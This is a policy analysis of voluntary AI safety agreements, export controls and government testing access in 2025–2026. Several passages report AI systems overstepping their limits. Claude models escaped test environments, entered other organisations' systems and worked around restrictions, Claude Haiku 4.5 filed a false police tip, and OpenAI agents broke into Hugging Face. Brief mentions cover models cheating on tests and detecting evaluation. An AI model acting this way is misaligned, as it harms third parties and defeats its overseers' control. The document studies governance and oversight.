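Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department restricts exports of civilian goods and technology with possible military uses. Its rules also cover "deemed exports", which are releases of controlled technology to foreigners within the United States. The department can impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately, without public consultation, by sending it an "is informed" letter. It had already used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* described the June directive as the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model.

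Rozenshtein, writing for the legal site Lawfare three days after the letter, found the legal basis plausible but thought it depended on what the government was trying to control. He considered three possibilities:

- Model weights are the clearest case, because they are the technology itself. But users never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.
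- Some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed for a cyberattack. That could justify restricting those answers. To ban all foreign use on this ground, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters weren't good enough.
- Remote use of the model might itself be an export, but the rules have not traditionally treated foreigners' use of American online software that way. The House had passed a bill in January to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

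Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* also identified the 2018 act as the likely authority. It said private letters had been used before, but called this one's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world. Commerce normally uses such letters for dealings with particular parties that may be involved in weapons programmes. Since the letters are private, other developers couldn't tell whether they would face the same treatment. The article suggested that Commerce publish guidance on the threat and what a company must do about it.

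After Bloomberg published the letter, the legal case looked weaker. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* pointed out that Lutnick had cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, but had restricted people from everywhere. A deemed export also requires a "release" of technology, and someone who types a question into Fable never sees its weights or source code. Commerce could answer that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training their own model on large numbers of its answers. The essay called this a stretch, because the rules don't treat finished software as a deemed export even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

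No court is known to have settled whether Commerce could legally impose the controls. The company Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, and judges are often reluctant to rule on an order that no longer applies. Commerce could use the same power again while its legality is still in doubt.

### Does the threat help or hurt cooperation?

Anthropic had broken no known agreement, so the directive wasn't enforcement in the ordinary sense. But on 30 June, after the directive, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, staff to work with its testers, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and a large allocation of computing power. These commitments are more specific than anything NIST has published about its own agreements.

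One reading is that non-binding agreements get their force from powers the government could use instead. CAISI can't compel a developer to hand over a model, but its parent department, Commerce, can take that developer's best product off the market. Political scientists call this the shadow of hierarchy, meaning that companies cooperate more readily when the state could otherwise impose its own terms. Rinehart (2026) argued in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* that Commerce had "strong-armed" Anthropic into changing its safety protocols. OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 also fits this reading.

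The threat may have achieved little. Anthropic had already worked with US government testers for nearly two years, and it acknowledged that its list combined existing work with new proposals. UK AISI has also had some of the deepest access of any government tester, although Britain is not known to have used a comparable power against a developer. Background threats may help, but the British case suggests that an institute can get extensive access without them.

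On the other reading, unpredictable threats make developers share less. A cyber law expert who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg Government asked why a developer would collaborate if it believed the government's testing was inaccurate and could still lead to such aggressive action. Anthropic had let officials test Fable before launch and still lost it three days after release. But the report that led to that loss came from Amazon, not from a test under an agreement, so the episode is better evidence that cooperation doesn't protect a developer than that it gets one punished.

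In August, five Democratic senators warned in a letter from Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) that developers might delay releases and customers might turn to Chinese models. They noted that the share price of one Chinese lab under US trade restrictions roughly doubled after the directive, but one share price is weak evidence of a general shift. Allies also had cause to worry. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reported that Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost that access days later.

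No developer is known to have left a testing agreement because of the June directive, and the largest ones accepted the voluntary framework in August. If the threat has done damage, it is more likely to have made developers less frank. A company can deliver every model on time but volunteer fewer doubts about it, or adjust its safeguards to please officials. Anthropic's new filter may be a small example of such an adjustment, since it blocks behaviour the company considered routine defensive work. The senators described a possible drawback of such caution. After OpenAI's models broke into another company's network in July, the victim had to use a Chinese model to investigate because American models kept refusing to help.

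Both readings can be partly right. Threats probably work best for getting companies to sign agreements or deliver models, because officials can check whether they have done so. It is harder for officials to detect what a company has chosen not to mention. If the government published rules for when it will intervene, it would keep much of the pressure on developers while giving them less reason to withhold information.

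### Ordinary reasons to comply

Developers usually cooperate without anyone threatening them. Some hope to influence or avoid future legislation, but they also have more immediate reasons.

Reputation is one means of enforcement. A developer caught skipping a promised test would face bad publicity and questions from business customers. But someone has to notice the skipped test, which is hard when the terms are secret or as loose as those in the British memoranda. Reputation also matters less if competitors are skipping tests too.

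In normal times, developers' best reason to cooperate is probably that the findings are useful, because the institutes give them skilled attackers at little cost. OpenAI, for example, had good reason to fix the flaws in ChatGPT Agent. This reason is weaker when acting on a finding would delay a launch, as with UK AISI's evidence on monitoring GPT-6 Astra, which offered no quick fix.

Government contracts give developers a reason to stay on good terms with officials, but that leverage doesn't promote safety if the government wants something else. In February 2026 the Department of War labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", the first American company to receive that designation, and the two have been fighting about it in court. The directive of 5 June then ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology, which gives developers that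 want those contracts a reason to drop some of their own restrictions. Anthropic kept working with government testers despite the dispute, so losing government business doesn't necessarily end cooperation.

Classified expertise is harder to replace, because a company can't get it by hiring more staff. It helps less with problems such as agents that cheat on tests, where the developer may understand its model better than any official. It also loses much of its value when officials won't explain what worries them. In June, for example, Anthropic had to work from a report that it believed, but did not know, was the basis of the government's order.

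## How well voluntary promises have been kept

Developers have good reasons to cooperate even when nobody can force them to, but it is hard to judge how well they have kept their promises. A company can hardly break a promise to "work toward" something, and it may keep a precise promise only because it already planned to do the same thing. Researchers know a good deal about how precise the promises were, less about whether companies kept them, and very little about what companies would have done without them.

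### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to attack their own models to find dangerous abilities (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on their models, research risks to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

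The July text covered only models more powerful than any already on the market. A company whose new model only matched its competitors' could have argued that the promises did not apply to it. The September version narrowed this gap by comparing each new model with the company's own previous best.

Two years later, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the first comprehensive check, scoring all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They used the wording of the eight commitments to split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: secure storage, a programme for detecting insider threats, and access only for staff who need it. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described.

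Two researchers each scored every company independently and had to back each score with a source and a quotation. They disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 scores and settled these with their colleagues. They blamed much of the disagreement on vague wording in the commitments, which also makes it hard for a company to know whether it has kept them.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%. Scores also varied widely between commitments:

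| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 23% |

The paper's abstract gives a score of 17% for the security of model weights. The difference between this and the other figure equals the score of one company, Palantir, which gets full marks in the paper's table and zero in its text. Model weight security was the worst area on either figure.

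Companies scored highest on watermarking, but the scores overstate their performance. Half of the companies made no audio or image models, and most of these passed by default. The other half averaged 84%, but they could earn points for having a watermark without showing that it worked well. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2025) tested several watermarks on five samples each. The detector found Meta's audio watermark in only one of ten clips altered by changing the speed or adding noise, while Meta's image and video watermarks survived similar treatment in 19 of 20 cases. The samples were tiny, but they expose a problem with the promise to develop "robust" mechanisms, which is that nobody had defined how much editing a robust watermark should survive.

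Public reporting was also uneven. All 16 companies described what their models could do, but only five published safety evaluations. Companies already have a commercial reason to advertise their models' abilities, as Wang and colleagues pointed out, so full compliance on that point is weak evidence that the pledge had an effect. Publishing safety evaluations is a better test because the results can embarrass the company.

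Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, both through their 2024 agreements with the US institute. This is a modest argument for bilateral agreements, because the White House had asked companies to "work toward" sharing information but hadn't said with whom, and the agreements specified a recipient. But the researchers gave credit for the agreements themselves, without seeing what the companies had shared.

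Google got no point here, although it had given UK AISI its Gemini Ultra model before release. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reported the test, citing three people with knowledge of it, but the scoring method excluded press reports. The study's main weakness is that it can score only what companies choose to publish, and of the eight commitments, only the one on public reporting included a promise to publish anything. A company that protected its weights very well but kept the details secret, possibly for good security reasons, would score zero. Still, each of the three points for weight security went to at least one company, so the others could probably have published more.

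The study can't establish whether the commitments changed anyone's behaviour, because it has no comparison with companies that didn't sign or with the signatories' conduct before 2023. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, against 45% for the September group, though both had more than 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the scores partly reflect existing practices rather than the effect of signing. For future pledges, the researchers proposed that each company publish a report six months after signing that explains what it did and which of those steps it would not otherwise have taken.

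### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The companies' next major set of promises was more precise. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that others joined later. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework, a policy that explains how it measures and manages severe risks. According to the law firm Freshfields, the framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable. Each company also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep a risk below its threshold. The thresholds were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

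Anyone can check whether a company has published the framework it promised. Of the 20 companies that had signed by the end of 2025, 12 had done so, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The other eight had not delivered what they promised about ten months after the deadline. Mistral AI, Inflection AI, Zhipu AI, Minimax, 01.AI and the Technology Innovation Institute had published nothing, IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones.

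A framework can omit important elements. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, updated December 2025) lists which elements each of the 12 frameworks contains. Nine contain capability thresholds, nine contain conditions for halting deployment, and eight contain conditions for halting development. Only six contain all three: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By this count, fewer than a third of the signatories had put the core of the Seoul promise into writing. METR recorded only whether an element was present, so some of the six may still have weak conditions.

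The frameworks are often loosely worded. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 documents against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. The researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit that helped G42 write its framework, which came third.

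An industry this young was bound to score badly against nuclear power, so the reasons for the low scores are more useful than the scores. Companies wrote that they "may consider" pausing development, or would act "as appropriate". They promised to prevent "severe" harm without defining it measurably. None of the 12 promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference, which matters for any institute that relies on a developer for access. A framework this vague is hard to break. Companies could be more precise, since one that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54%.

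A company can change even a specific framework when it becomes inconvenient. xAI's draft framework contained exact capability thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded the thresholds for cyber capability, and the final framework, published in August, omitted them. xAI had also committed to sharing its evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), an assessment of several kinds of AI governance, rated voluntary commitments "failing" on four of six dimensions, partly because companies can revise them on their own.

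The Seoul summit offers the best evidence that a voluntary promise can change what companies do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed, and would probably have kept them without a summit. The other nine published theirs afterwards. Several, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, did so in the last days before the deadline, the French summit of February 2025. It's hard to explain that timing without the deadline. The companies met it, but were much less thorough about the contents of the frameworks, which the Seoul text left mostly to them.

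The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, was harsher, reporting that month that most of the original signatories, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not met every part of the promise. Both judgements can be right, because a company can publish on time and still leave out something it agreed to include.

### Early access for UK AISI, 2023 to 2025

The British government obtained a promise of early access to AI models before it had worked out what access it wanted. In May 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street, and each agreed to let officials test models before release. The following month Sunak announced that the companies would give "early or priority access". TIME reported that officials were still trying to decide what that meant.

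Officials first asked for the model weights. The companies refused because giving their most valuable property to one government would make it harder to refuse others. Officials dropped the request after realising they could do most of their tests through an ordinary chat interface. They did get the companies to agree not to keep logs of the tests run on company servers, since a developer that could watch a test might adjust its model to pass.

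At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments and companies endorsed a plan to test new models "both pre- and post-deployment", according to the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*. The announcement contained no dates or terms of access. UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) said it was unclear whether the agreement was binding. According to a UK Parliament transcript, Michelle Donelan, the minister responsible, nevertheless described it to MPs as a "landmark agreement".

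Six months later, MPs on the House of Commons science committee were "concerned" by suggestions that the institute had been unable to get unreleased models, Computer Weekly reported. They asked the government to list the models it had tested before release, what it had found and what the developers had changed as a result. They also wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused access, according to Rowe in *MPs on AI*.

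The committee did not identify a developer that had broken its promise, and it may not have known that the institute had already tested Gemini Ultra, which Google released in February 2024. Because of the secrecy around testing, Google got no credit for cooperating, any company that had refused escaped blame, and MPs had to rely on rumours.

By January 2025, the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before launch: Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These figures don't give a compliance rate, because some of the other models may have launched before developers made the promise, or been too weak to be worth testing early. Calculating a rate would require a list of every model that developers should have submitted, and neither side has published one.

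The clearest case of late access is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released to the public on 25 March 2025 without publishing any safety results. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, records that on 3 April Google's head of product for Gemini defended the omission by calling the release "experimental". By then, Google had offered the model to all its free users. It published a short model card 22 days after the release and detailed test results on 28 April.

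Google would not tell Fortune (2025) in April whether UK AISI had tested Gemini 2.5. In an open letter on 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of "a troubling breach of trust". Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, including by UK AISI, "and Gemini 2.5 is no exception". That was true, but it omitted that Google had shared the model with the institute only after the release, as the company told TIME.

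Google has a stronger case for having kept its Seoul commitments than for having kept the promise Sunak announced in 2023. At Seoul, companies agreed to report their models' capabilities and risks publicly, and to explain how governments and other outsiders had taken part in testing. They set no deadline, so Google could claim to have complied, though five months late. Testing a model only after launch is harder to reconcile with Sunak's announcement, since "early" has little meaning once the public has the model, but Google could still point to the words "or priority". The memorandum it signed that December, after this criticism, repeated the word "priority" without defining it.

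Other companies avoided promises by disputing whether a product counted. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). OpenAI released Deep Research in February 2025 and published its safety report 22 days later, saying it had tested the product rigorously. The parliamentarians' letter suggested a better definition of deployment, under which a model is deployed when the public can use it. That definition would burden a company only if it wanted to launch before its safety work was ready.

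Access improved after that spring. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic let the institute work on unreleased safeguards for months. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos, and it published its findings six days after the announcement, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The terms had barely changed since 2023, so access probably improved because the institute had become better at finding flaws, which gave developers more reason to invite it in. Such access can disappear quickly, as the September 2026 dispute with Washington showed.

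### What developers disclosed in 2026

Another test of companies' good faith is what they disclose after something goes wrong. In 2026 no federal law required a developer to tell the public that its model had attacked someone, although California and the EU had set deadlines for reporting some serious incidents. None of the American pledges set such a deadline. The most the companies had promised, in a 2023 commitment to the White House, was to work toward sharing information on dangerous capabilities.

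OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed around the end of July that their models had broken into other companies' systems, and Meta followed in the first week of August. Three competitors admitted serious failures within days of each other, which is a better record than the vague pledges gave reason to expect. But the victims knew about some of the break-ins and could have revealed them. Meta also had less to lose by disclosing after two other companies had done so, and more to lose if someone else exposed it.

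OpenAI's case shows how long such problems can go unnoticed. The public learned of the break-in at Hugging Face almost three months after the agents took their first steps towards it in early May. UK AISI published an account of its own July incident a week after noticing it. That incident was smaller and easier to investigate, but a week is evidently enough for an honest first report.

Anthropic disclosed incidents in stages. By September it had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to Mascellino. On 9 October it published a broader report on unintended actions that Claude had taken on real websites during tests and internal use. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In most of the cases, the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

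In one of these cases, in July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police had marked the tip as spam, so it apparently did no damage, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A false lead in a murder case could waste detectives' time or put an innocent person under suspicion, so the police needed to know about it within days.

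The October report is a mixed result for voluntary disclosure. Anthropic looked for problems beyond those already in the news, published embarrassing examples and suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. But it was slow, and it judged for itself that the overall impact was minimal, which outsiders can't check without the underlying records. The published cases are a small part of the tens of thousands of incidents reportedly under investigation that autumn, and outsiders can't say how the companies chose them.

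By contrast, on 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, which was sensible because attackers could have used the details. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers.

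The public doesn't know when the two companies made the discoveries, so it can't tell how quickly they acted. The government had time to respond before the announcement. On 2 December, the National Security Agency urged the operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to the newer standards. Britain's cybersecurity agency, briefed by the Americans, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. So outsiders had checked the claim before most people heard of it, which no one had done for Anthropic's list of incidents.

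The companies had strong reasons of their own to warn officials about the cryptography. They rely on encryption to protect their models and customers, and both brought forward their switch to the newer standards. Reporting a discovery also makes a developer look capable and responsible. The December notice is therefore weak evidence that developers will report promptly when the news is bad for them, such as when admitting that a model lied to the police would make them look careless.

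### The European carmakers' agreement

AI companies' promises are too recent and too hard to measure for anyone to know their long-term effect. An older agreement on car emissions has a clearer result. In 1998 the European carmakers' association, ACEA, promised the European Commission that its members would cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars sold in the EU to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008, about a quarter less than in 1995. Japanese and Korean manufacturers made the same promise for 2009.

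The industry missed its precise target, delivering roughly 70% of the promised cut. New cars from all manufacturers averaged 186 grams in 1995 and about 154 grams in 2008. The carmakers blamed customers who wanted larger cars and safety rules that made cars heavier. But the promise was collective, with no target for each company, so a manufacturer of heavy cars could hope that its competitors would make the cuts.

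Some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway. Drivers were switching to diesel cars, which usually emit less carbon dioxide per kilometre, and many countries taxed diesel more lightly than petrol.

The Commission concluded in 2007 that the industry would miss the target and proposed a law, which the EU adopted in 2009. The regulation set an average of 130 grams, phased in from 2012 to 2015. Each manufacturer had its own target and had to pay a charge on every car sold for each gram by which its average exceeded that target. The industry reached 130 grams in 2013, two years early, and about 120 grams in 2015. Average emissions fell by about 1.5% a year from 1995 to 2008 and by about 3.5% a year over the next seven years.

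Those figures come from laboratory tests, and manufacturers became better at passing them. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found that in 2001 cars emitted less than 10% more on the road than in the laboratory, but by 2015 they emitted about 40% more. So the regulation worked less well than it appears from the official figures. AI testers face a similar problem with models that detect when they are being tested.

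The carmakers' failure was unusual for a voluntary environmental agreement. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reviewed such agreements in *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy* (2003) and found that participants had met most of the targets. But it found only a few cases in which the environment had improved significantly more than it would have without the agreement. Companies had mostly promised what they expected to do anyway. An ambitious promise that a company partly breaks can therefore achieve more than an easy one it keeps, which is a good reason not to rank AI companies only by the share of promises they have kept.

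The comparison with AI fails because the danger of an AI model is harder to measure than a car's carbon dioxide emissions. The law already required a test that gave a car's emissions as a single number before it could be sold, and governments knew how many of each model people had bought, so the Commission could see the industry falling behind years before the deadline. No similar number exists for the danger of an AI model, and developers set the terms of many of the relevant tests.

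The carmakers' agreement ran for ten years, several times longer than UK AISI has existed, before the EU replaced it. The EU could wait that long because one car that emits too much does very little damage, whereas a single release of a dangerous AI model could cause serious harm within days.

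## How long agreements last and what can override them

End dates are a poor guide to how long agreements between governments and AI developers will last. The oldest, made in the United States in August 2024, are a little over two years old, and the government has already renegotiated them. The European carmakers' agreement, by comparison, lasted ten years.

Either party can end a memorandum at any time, and the main consequences are embarrassment and the loss of whatever the other side was providing. A developer would lose some free expert testing, while an institute would lose its early view of the newest models, which is most of its purpose. A government that never signed the agreement can also press a developer to stop carrying it out, which leaves the agreement in force but inactive.

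Some benefits would outlast an agreement. Trained staff could test other models. UK AISI has published its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use, so it would remain available even if the institute closed. Results from older models would still serve as a baseline for newer ones, though a less useful one each year. Working habits, such as weekly calls between testers and a company's engineers, are less likely to last because they depend on particular people.

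### The American change of government

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 led to the founding of the US institute. It also used the Defense Production Act to make developers report on the training and safety testing of their most powerful models. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, which ended the reporting duty. The Commerce Department never finalised its proposed rule requiring regular reports. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued, though they were less than five months old and legally much weaker than the reporting duty.

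The voluntary memoranda outlasted the compulsory reporting duty because they didn't depend on Biden's order and stayed in effect without anyone having to act. The reporting duty existed only under that order, which the next president could withdraw in a day. If Congress had written the duty into a statute, Trump would have needed Congress to repeal it.

The institute's first director left in February 2025, and NIST dismissed dozens of its newer employees early that year. Axios reported that people expected the institute to turn from AI safety to speeding up AI development. In June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it CAISI and told it to concentrate on demonstrable national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, assess foreign models, and resist what his department saw as burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. CAISI still worked with developers,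 and that summer it attacked ChatGPT Agent to test it, with OpenAI's help.

By May 2026 the government had renegotiated both agreements. The texts are secret, but the announcements that NIST made in August 2024 and May 2026 give some idea of what changed:

| | August 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject in the title | "AI Safety Research" | "Frontier AI National Security Testing" |
| Developers | Anthropic and OpenAI | The same two, plus Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
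| Access to models | Before and after release | Before and after release |
| Testers | The institute | The institute and evaluators from across government, including in classified settings |
| Purpose | Research on risks, suggestions for safety improvements | Voluntary product improvements, knowledge of AI capabilities and foreign competition |
| Role for Britain | Planned cooperation with UK AISI on feedback | Not mentioned |

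Access continued and now covers more than twice as many developers. The word "safety" doesn't appear in the May announcement, but the testing itself probably changed less than that suggests. The institute's 2024 tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 already covered hacking and biology, which fit easily under "national security". The bigger changes are in who sees the results and what the government wants them for. An official who uses the results to judge how far ahead of China an American company is may not care much whether the company fixes a fault in its model.

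Outsiders can't tell when the renegotiation took place or what Anthropic and OpenAI asked for in return. They also can't tell whether the new texts require more of the companies or only describe the same cooperation in the new administration's language.

The survival of the American agreements is weaker evidence of durability than it seems, because no one in power is known to have seriously tried to end them. Ending them would have saved very little money, and the government would have lost its insight into the models. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview gave the administration its own reason to want tests.

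An agreement can also stay in force but lose importance. NIST wrote in its May announcement that CAISI would be the industry's primary contact in government for testing commercial AI. Four weeks later, Trump's order assigned the review of covered frontier models to other departments.

### The dispute over British access

The second test began on 1 September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to UK AISI. This was the first time the company had bypassed the institute, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). American testers did get the model, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) names METR as an outside evaluator. OpenAI was still cooperating with UK AISI, which tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September.

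It was unfortunate that UK AISI did not test Mythos 5.1 before its release, because it knew the behaviour of the previous version, Mythos 5, better than almost anyone outside Anthropic and was well placed to check whether the new one had really improved. Mythos 5 had caused most of the trouble in UK AISI's July incident. Anthropic reported that severely harmful actions in a simulated test had fallen from roughly 80% of runs with Mythos 5 to about 30% with Mythos 5.1 (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in cyber tests.

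Two explanations seemed plausible at first. The first was that Mythos 5.1 was off limits, because Anthropic had restricted it to American organisations while it worked with the US government on wider access. But Anthropic had placed a similar limit on Mythos 5, as Ticong pointed out, and UK AISI had tested that model anyway. The second was caution, because Anthropic had paused some outside cyber evaluations after the July incident.

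A third explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) attributes the request to the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), a Reuters report, says Politico's sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day, so the request itself is fairly well established.

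The American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. This is somewhat reasonable, because attackers could use a model that finds unknown flaws in American networks, and each additional organisation that has the model increases the risk of a leak. The official added that the US went first "because they're American companies", and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. Earlier British tests are consistent with that, since American testers may have gone first each time. But British officials probably didn't know of any such policy, since the Financial Times found concern among them about the loss of Mythos 5.1.

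A request to wait can have the same effect as a ban, because developers don't postpone launches for British testers. If American officials used most of the time before a release, UK AISI might get two days with a model, or none. It had already run out of time with GPT-6 Astra, even though it received that model without any known delay. UK AISI could still test a model after launch, but by then the developer would be relying on its own safeguards to protect the public.

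#### What the companies did

Anthropic appears to have complied with the request, according to Politico, though the dates don't quite fit. Butcher (2026) wrote in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the White House had ordered companies to stop sharing models in September, prompting Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic launched that model on 1 September, so either the White House made its request earlier or Anthropic had another reason. Butcher also called it an order, while Politico and the Telegraph described a request, and no legal document has surfaced.

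It is harder to establish whether OpenAI held back a model. On 22 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connected the White House's request to these launches and wrote that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. Neither company confirmed this to Kelly, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Anthropic therefore held back at least one model, but OpenAI may have held back none.

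#### The British response

The British government said very little publicly. When the Mythos 5.1 story broke, the Cabinet Office replied that UK AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to the model. Trump and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, met at the United Nations on 22 September, two days before Politico's report, but neither government has said whether they discussed the matter.

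Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, privately lobbied the Americans. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that they had reversed their position and restored British access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters, according to The Straits Times. Narayan was due to argue in a speech the following day that AI companies couldn't be left to regulate themselves.

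Britain had no legal claim, so quiet lobbying was probably its best option. A public quarrel would have put pressure on Anthropic, which had not caused the problem, and might have made it harder for the US government to back down. The disadvantage of quiet lobbying is that outsiders don't know what Britain offered in return, if anything.

#### How things stood in early December

The best evidence that access has resumed is the tests themselves. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next Mythos model on 9 November. Two days later, Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reviewed the model's system card and listed a section on testing by UK AISI. Two days is hardly enough time for UK AISI to test the model and Anthropic to write up the results, so UK AISI almost certainly had access before release. On 1 December, UK AISI published cyber tests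 of GPT-6.2 Astra that it ran with OpenAI's safeguards switched off, which would have required OpenAI's help.

Both companies are therefore working with UK AISI again on their most capable models. It is unclear whether American officials still test them first. The reported reversal would let UK AISI test models before release but would not guarantee it any particular amount of time. Neither government has published terms that would stop the White House from making the same request again.

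### Why the memoranda did not protect access

Anthropic broke no published promise when it withheld Mythos 5.1. Of the three developers with British memoranda, only Google DeepMind had promised "priority" access, and Politico didn't name it as a target of the White House's request to wait. If it had been asked, Google DeepMind could have argued that giving Britain access second still counted as priority.

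A binding contract could have protected Britain from informal American pressure, but not from a formal order. A request from a foreign government doesn't excuse a company from its contracts, so Anthropic would have had to breach the contract, persuade the White House to drop the request, or ask it for a formal order. But English courts generally won't enforce a promise to do something that is illegal in the country where the company has to do it, and the Commerce Department had shown in June that it could restrict foreign access to Anthropic's models overnight.

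Britain's 2024 memorandum with the United States was no better suited to the problem. It covered joint work by the two institutes, which could continue even if the White House asked developers to withhold their models. The Commerce Department had also made its commitment under a previous president, while the request came from an office inside the current White House. Commerce officials had no authority to overrule that office, even if they considered the request a breach of the memorandum's spirit.

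The two governments could write a more relevant clause in which each agrees not to ask developers to withhold models from the other's institute, or at least to give a few weeks' notice and a written reason first. It would probably be no more binding than the rest of the agreement, but with it British officials could have cited a specific promise in September instead of a general expectation of good relations.

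### Money and people

Access is useful only if an institute continues to exist and has enough money and skilled staff to use it. No law guarantees that either institute will continue to exist. UK AISI is a directorate of a ministry, and a minister could merge or close it without asking Parliament. In 2024 Congress considered a bill to establish the American institute in law, but didn't pass it.

CAISI's budget of $10 million a year is tiny for the job. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year, including overheads, that would pay for 40 people and no computing. UK AISI has about £66 million a year, and Bloomberg described it as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. Congress sets CAISI's budget annually, whereas British ministries usually learn theirs several years ahead. This makes hiring easier, although a finance minister looking for savings can reopen those budgets.

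A steady budget may not be enough for either institute. Agents do better in tests that allow them more computing power, so a thorough test becomes more expensive as models improve. An institute that can afford only short tests could keep all its agreements and still lose much of their value.

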